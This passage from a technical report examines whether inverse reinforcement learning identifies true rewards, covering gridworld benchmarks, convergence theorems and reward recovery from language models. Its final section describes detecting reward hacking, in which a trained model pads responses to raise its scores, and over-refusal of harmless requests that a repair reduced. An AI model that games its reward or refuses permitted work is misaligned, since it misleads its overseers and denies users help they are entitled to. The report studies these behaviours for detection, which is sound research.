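The maps were 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised cells. The demonstrators were an optimal agent and five biased ones. Two of the biased agents discounted hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated how reliably its moves would succeed, and one underestimated it. Each demonstrator also had a noisy version, for a total of 12. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured the true reward each plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

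| Planner | All 12 demonstrators | Optimal | Optimal with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network copying an optimal agent, then fixed | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network copying a noisy agent, then fixed | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learned with the rewards, near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned with the rewards, no such start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

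Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost useless, but the planner and reward together predicted behaviour better. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, they predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent with the near-optimal start. Predicting behaviour well therefore did not show that the inferred reward was good.

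It seems more likely that the network learned to use the reward map in a way no ordinary planner could interpret than that it simply reversed the reward's sign. Such a failure would resemble the degenerate planners that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A reversed reward would send the agent to the penalised cells and give a score well below zero. A mixture of correct and reversed rewards could average out near zero, but the scores would vary widely between repetitions, and the reported variation was small. A general planner can be wrong in many more ways than β can, and the near-optimal start avoided these errors as well as the wrong sign.

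Joint training also gave better results than keeping the copied planner fixed. It raised the score for the noisy version of the optimal agent from 8.5 to 91.3, but raised the score for the optimal agent itself only slightly. The copied planner supplied the general relationship between reward and behaviour, and training on the demonstrations then corrected it for noise.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the result because the network was an imperfect planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1. They concluded that the accuracy lost by using the network outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion. The exact planner averaged only 71.9 over all 12 demonstrators, because it scored below 10 for two of the noisy ones. An exact planner is better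 when its model of the demonstrator is roughly right, but an observer often can't tell whether it is.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, later repeated the benchmark with 30 trials and added a method without a planner. They trained a network on 5,000 pairs of policies and true rewards to predict the reward map directly from the policy. For every kind of demonstrator, the network scored close to the maximum and at least as high as the planner learned from known rewards. They suggest that it did better because it does not first approximate the demonstrator's planning and then invert the approximation.

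This method also chooses differently between equally good rewards. If several rewards in the training data lead to the same policy, a network that minimises squared error should predict their average, weighted by each reward's probability given the behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that the prediction converges to this average with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model. The training examples, whose rewards are known, then determine the scale, sign and shaping of the predicted reward. Such examples are easy to produce in simulation, but inferring a person's reward would require many examples from demonstrators who behave like that person and whose true rewards are already known.

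## Neural-network rewards: convergence proofs and language-model tests

Researchers usually represent the reward with a neural network when there are too many states to list in a table, as with camera images or text. Papers on these methods often conflate three claims: that training converges, that the learned policy matches the demonstrator's, and that the learned reward is the demonstrator's.

The two-option example shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. If a program stores each reward as the square of a parameter and starts both parameters at zero, the gradient is zero and the parameters never change. Training has converged, but the model predicts the first option 50 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent. If the program stores the rewards directly, the prediction becomes exactly right, but the learned rewards still depend on their starting values and may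 differ from the demonstrator's.

Closing this last gap requires the right model of the demonstrator and an assumption that removes every flat direction of the loss, such as an anchor in every state. More training or a larger network cannot close it.

### Why a wide network's loss is almost convex

The maximum-entropy loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex when the reward is a neural network, because the network's output is not linear in its weights. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, study a reward of the form

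r(x; θ) = (1/m) Σⱼ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ · x)

Here x is a list of features describing the state and action, and m is the width, the number of hidden units. Each bⱼ is set to 1 or −1 at random and then stays fixed, so training changes only the weights θ.

Training has two levels. The outer level adjusts the reward to make the demonstrator's actions more probable, and the inner level finds the noisily optimal policy for the current reward. Solving the inner problem fully after every change to the reward would be slow. One algorithm instead takes a few inner steps at first and adds one more each round. The other takes a single inner step per round, with separate step sizes for the two levels so that the policy can adjust quickly enough as the reward changes.

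Theorems 1 and 2 show that the average squared gradient after K rounds shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4) for the first algorithm and K^(−1/8) for the second, apart from an error that vanishes as the network gets wider. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds with the first algorithm and 256 times as many with the second. The first algorithm's rounds also get longer, so its total number of inner steps also grows by a factor of 256. Both theorems guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and the example with squared parameters shows that such a point can be useless.

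Zhang and colleagues use the width of the network to rule out bad stationary points. In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output, so training can fit the data while the network stays close to its linear approximation at the starting weights. The difference in return between the demonstrator and any fixed policy is therefore almost linear in the weights. Because the method maximises a likelihood, the useful property is concavity, rather than the convexity wanted when minimising a loss. Theorem 3 bounds the likelihood's departure from concavity by a term of order 1/√m, where m is the width. In the limit of infinite width, every stationary point has the highest possible likelihood. The theorem covers any two sets of weights, which seems too broad, since the linear approximation is good only near the starting weights and the algorithms don't keep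 the reward's weights there.

The reward that Zhang and colleagues call globally optimal is one that explains the behaviour as well as possible. If the network can express a reward that fits the behaviour, the learned policy matches the demonstrator's. Making the network wider isn't enough to identify the true reward, because a very wide network can also express shaped versions of it.

They also assume that the observer knows the true reward for one state and action. This single value is not enough to identify the reward function, although an anchor in every state would be. For the 80/20 policy in the two-state example, knowing that staying in L earns zero reward fixes v(L) but leaves v(R) free.

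Corollary 1 of Zhang and colleagues states that, with enough demonstrations, the learned reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. Every shaped version of the true reward also meets this criterion, so the corollary does not bound the error in the reward, even with a full anchor. The proof sketch never uses the known value. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the best reward is unique because the objective is nearly concave, but a concave function can have more than one maximiser.

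The number of demonstrations the corollary requires is also doubtful. It shrinks in proportion to 1/m², so a single demonstration would suffice for a wide enough network. But no network, however wide, can recover an 80/20 split from one recorded choice in the two-option example.

In tests on four simulated robots, with one recorded expert run for each, the single-step algorithm learned policies that earned between 83 and 99.5 per cent of the expert's return. A policy trained only to copy the expert's actions earned at most 13 per cent. These scores are good evidence that the algorithm reproduces behaviour, but they don't measure how close the learned rewards are to the true ones. The reward network had two layers of only 64 units, so it is also unclear whether the wide-network theory explains the results.

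### Convergence without convexity

Gradient descent can reach the minimum of a function f that isn't convex if f satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This requires that, for some positive number c,

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ c (f(x) − f*)

where f* is the lowest value of f. The squared gradient bounds the remaining error, so the gradient can be zero only at a minimum. With very small steps, f falls at the rate ‖∇f‖², which is at least 2c(f − f*), so the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2ct).

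In the two-option example with the 80/20 demonstrator, the condition holds with c = 0.32 as long as the difference between the two rewards is between 0 and 1.386. The condition guarantees that the loss reaches its minimum, but it doesn't determine which rewards attain it, because adding 100 to both rewards changes neither the loss nor the condition. If the rewards are stored as squares, the condition fails at zero, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is 0.193 above its minimum.

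In the lecture note on dynamic discrete choice, Kang combines this condition with an anchor. The method, called GLADIUS, trains a network to represent Q, and its loss has two parts. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrator's choices, which determines how the Q-values within each state compare. The second is a squared penalty for violating

Q(s,a₀) = r₀(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

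where a₀ is the anchor action in state s and r₀(s) is its known reward. This determines the overall level of the Q-values, and the other rewards then follow from them.

An observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can replace the expected value of the next state with the value of the state that actually followed, but this biases the result. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to states worth 1 and 3, and γ is 0.5. Even if Q is exactly right, each observed value differs from the average by 1, so the squared penalty is 0.25 instead of zero. Training can lower the penalty by moving the estimated values of the two states closer together. GLADIUS removes the bias by training a second network to predict the average value of the next state and subtracting the part of the penalty that is due to chance. Transitions are certain in this report's two-state example, so it needs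 no correction.

The sum of two functions that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition need not satisfy it. Kang's argument establishes the condition for the Q-values because the likelihood and the anchor penalty control different directions. Extending it to the network's weights requires that small changes in the weights can move the outputs at the recorded points in any combination. If J is the matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights, every eigenvalue of JJᵀ must be at least some μ > 0. The condition then holds for the weights with the constant μc in place of c.

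A linear model meets this requirement if its feature vectors at the recorded points are linearly independent. A very wide network with a smooth activation function meets it with high probability if training keeps the weights close to their starting values. Both models need at least as many weights as distinct recorded points.

The network's flexibility can undermine this result. If each state appears only once in a recording, as is normal when states are continuous, the network may be able to fit every choice ever more closely by raising the chosen action's Q-value without limit. The loss then has no minimum at finite Q-values, and the largest c that works falls towards zero along with the predicted probability of the other actions. The proof excludes this case by assuming that training stays in a bounded region that contains a minimum.

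Under these assumptions, the training loss after T training steps exceeds its minimum on average by at most an amount proportional to 1/T. To bound the error in Q, Kang also assumes that a small excess loss implies a small error. This bound has one part that shrinks at best as T^(−1/4) and another that shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of recorded steps. Training for ten times as many steps divides the bound on the excess loss by 10, but divides the first part of the bound on Q's error by about 1.8 at best. The error is an average over the demonstrator's visits, so estimates of Q for rare actions can remain poor.

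An algorithm can also have a known convergence rate without any guarantee that it identifies the reward. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) infer a probability distribution for each reward instead of a single number, with an algorithm that converges in on the order of 1/ε² iterations. Their loss compares the distribution of the demonstrator's returns with that of the learner's. Adding 3 to every reward would shift both distributions equally, so only the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, can determine the general level of the rewards.

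### What converges at the fast rate

The rates above describe how the result improves with more training. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask how it improves with the number n of recorded runs. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, so their theorem covers a neural network only if all its layers except the last are fixed in advance.

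They prove that two quantities shrink in proportion to 1/n, apart from terms that shrink faster. One is the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the learned policy predicts the demonstrator's runs than the best policy the features allow. Earlier bounds on this kind of excess error shrank only as 1/√n. The other is the squared error in the weights, measured as

(ω̂ − ω*)ᵀ H (ω̂ − ω*)

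where ω̂ is the estimate, ω* is the best-fitting list of weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at ω*.

H is zero along a flat direction, so this measure does not count errors in that direction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction at ω*. They show that this assumption is equivalent to identifiability, because two lists of weights lead to the same behaviour exactly when H is zero along their difference. If the assumption fails, the analysis still applies to the part of the reward that the data determine.

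Even when the reward is identified, the measure gives little weight to directions in which the loss is nearly flat. In the two-option example with λ = 1 and the second reward fixed at zero, H is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. For large n, the expected value of the measure is about 1/n whatever p is. But after 10,000 choices, the typical error in the inferred reward difference is 0.025 for a demonstrator who picks the first option 80 per cent of the time and 0.10 for one who picks it 99 per cent of the time.

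When the features can't express the demonstrator's reward, the estimate still converges at the same rate, but to the weights that best explain the behaviour. When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can converge faster than 1/n. When transitions are random, the convex loss may need more data than maximum likelihood, whose loss isn't convex. Whether any practical algorithm achieves the best rate in that case is an open question.

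### What a language model's responses can identify

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to write responses that get high scores from a reward model, which is usually another network fitted to people's choices between responses. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one. Researchers have tried to infer the reward from the responses of the original and trained models to check what the training taught.

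The simplest approach is to treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action, after which the process ends. If π₀ is the original model and π is the trained model, and training has reached its optimum, then π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ), where λ is the weight on the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

Since there are no later states, potential shaping reduces to the constant c(x) for each prompt. If each word were a separate action, shaping could move reward between words, but these changes would cancel over the whole response and again leave a constant for each prompt.

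Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 1 to 4 per cent and lowers that of another response to the same prompt from 2 to 1 per cent. The first response's reward must then be higher than the second's by λ log 8, or about 2.08λ. But the probabilities don't show whether either response has a higher reward than a response to a different prompt. The models before and after training therefore identify the reward up to its scale and one constant per prompt. Training may also stop before the optimum. The formula then gives a reward for which the trained model would be optimal, but this may differ from the reward used in training.

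### Does a narrower distribution mean less ambiguity?

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained several small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They tried to recover that reward from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original. They modelled the reward as a weighted sum of fixed text features, with a fixed temperature and a Gaussian prior on the weights centred on zero. This gives a posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the data.

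The inferred reward scored the trained model's response above the original model's in 75.2 per cent of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77.3 per cent for one with 8 billion. Even the true reward would score below 100 per cent on this test, because the original model sometimes writes the less toxic response. Testing whether the reward separates toxic from non-toxic texts is a better check. A randomly chosen non-toxic text scored higher than a toxic one about 83 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger.

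Bou and colleagues argue that their method also reduces the ambiguity. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. This lowered the logarithm of the posterior's volume from −196 with a single round to −897, while accuracy stayed about the same (76.0 and 75.2 per cent). The logarithm is a sum over all the features, so if there are 2,048 of them, the size of this model's internal states, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by about 16 per cent. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both versions used the same pairs, the difference comes from the approximation.

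The approximation treats the weights as independent, so its posterior can shrink even when the data do not identify the reward. In the two-option example, suppose there are 100 choices, λ = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 1 for each reward. The choices depend only on the difference between the rewards, so the exact posterior standard deviation of each reward is about 0.72, and more data cannot reduce it below about 0.71. An approximation that treats the rewards as independent gives a standard deviation of about 0.24, which approaches zero as the number of choices grows.

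They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data, and conclude that the method can flag unfamiliar inputs. This may be useful, but the formula largely guarantees the correlation, because the uncertainty is a weighted sum of the squared features and so grows as the features move away from their average.

A final test used the inferred reward to train the original model. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but are meaningless. With the posteriors from later rounds, it wrote normal sentences, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true classifier. The later rewards are therefore usable training objectives, but other rewards could pass the same test.

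### Better predictions from a worse reward

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) used a similar design, with 20,000 pairs for each model. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward is trained only on these pairs, to separate the two responses by a larger margin. The algorithm finds failures either from its own scores or with the help of true toxicity labels.

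They prove that the added constraints shrink the set of feasible rewards, and conclude that the result can't be further from the true reward. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. In some pairs, the trained model's response is the more toxic one. The true reward scores that response lower, which the method counts as an error, so it pushes the inferred reward away from the true one.

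The table gives their results for Pythia-410M, a small open language model. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward classifies responses, and higher is better. The last column gives a version of the STARC distance. It is 0 if the inferred scores match the true ones up to an added constant and a positive factor, and 2 if they are exactly opposite.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
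| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from true labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from true labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from own scores | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The two versions that find failures from their own scores have the best F1, but their rewards are the furthest from the true reward. Their distances also vary more between repetitions than those of the standard methods. The paper's text states the opposite on both points. Only the versions that used true labels came closer to the true reward than the standard methods, and those labels provide information about the reward that isn't in the demonstrations.

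Training a model on the failure-aware reward reduced the share of toxic responses to about 6 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a standard inferred reward and 4 per cent for the true reward. But the table shows that neither better classification nor a smaller feasible set reliably indicates a more accurate reward.

### Comparing the inferred reward with a known one

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test. They want to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without writing better responses, for example by padding them. They trained Llama-2-7B separately against five published reward models and tried to recover each reward model from the responses.

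The algorithm trains a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also includes several of the original model's responses to the same prompt. The optimal score for each response is log [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus any constant that depends only on the prompt, so the network can learn the reward without calculating the responses' probabilities. The paper's formula omits λ, which amounts to setting it to 1, so the reward's scale is a convention.

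The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its table shows that only one reward model reached it. The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 83.8 to 87.8 per cent of cases. These results compare the inferred reward with the reward model itself, not only with the behaviour it produced, so they show that the reward was approximately recovered on the kinds of responses these models write. If the correlations pool responses to different prompts, they also depend on the constants c(x), which the data do not determine.

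Beigi and colleagues then trained the original model on the inferred reward. GPT-4 preferred the resulting responses to those of the model trained on the true reward in 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. In a comparison of methods, the average score under the true reward rose from 2.15 to 4.41, close to the 4.55 of the model trained on the true reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model fell from 0.046 to 0.024, so by this measure the new training closed about half the gap.

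Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward network. It copied the behaviour even better, with a score of 4.52 and a win rate of 49.6 per cent. Copying behaviour well therefore doesn't prove that a method has found the reward.

Beigi and colleagues say they need only a reward that explains how training changed the model, not the exact one. They break the inferred reward into features and find those that are unusually active in known examples of reward hacking. Penalising these features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. The repair works without full identification, but the feature scores should be treated more cautiously as evidence of what the model was trained to pursue. A feature that depends only on the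 prompt adds the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt, so comparing those responses can't determine the feature's weight.
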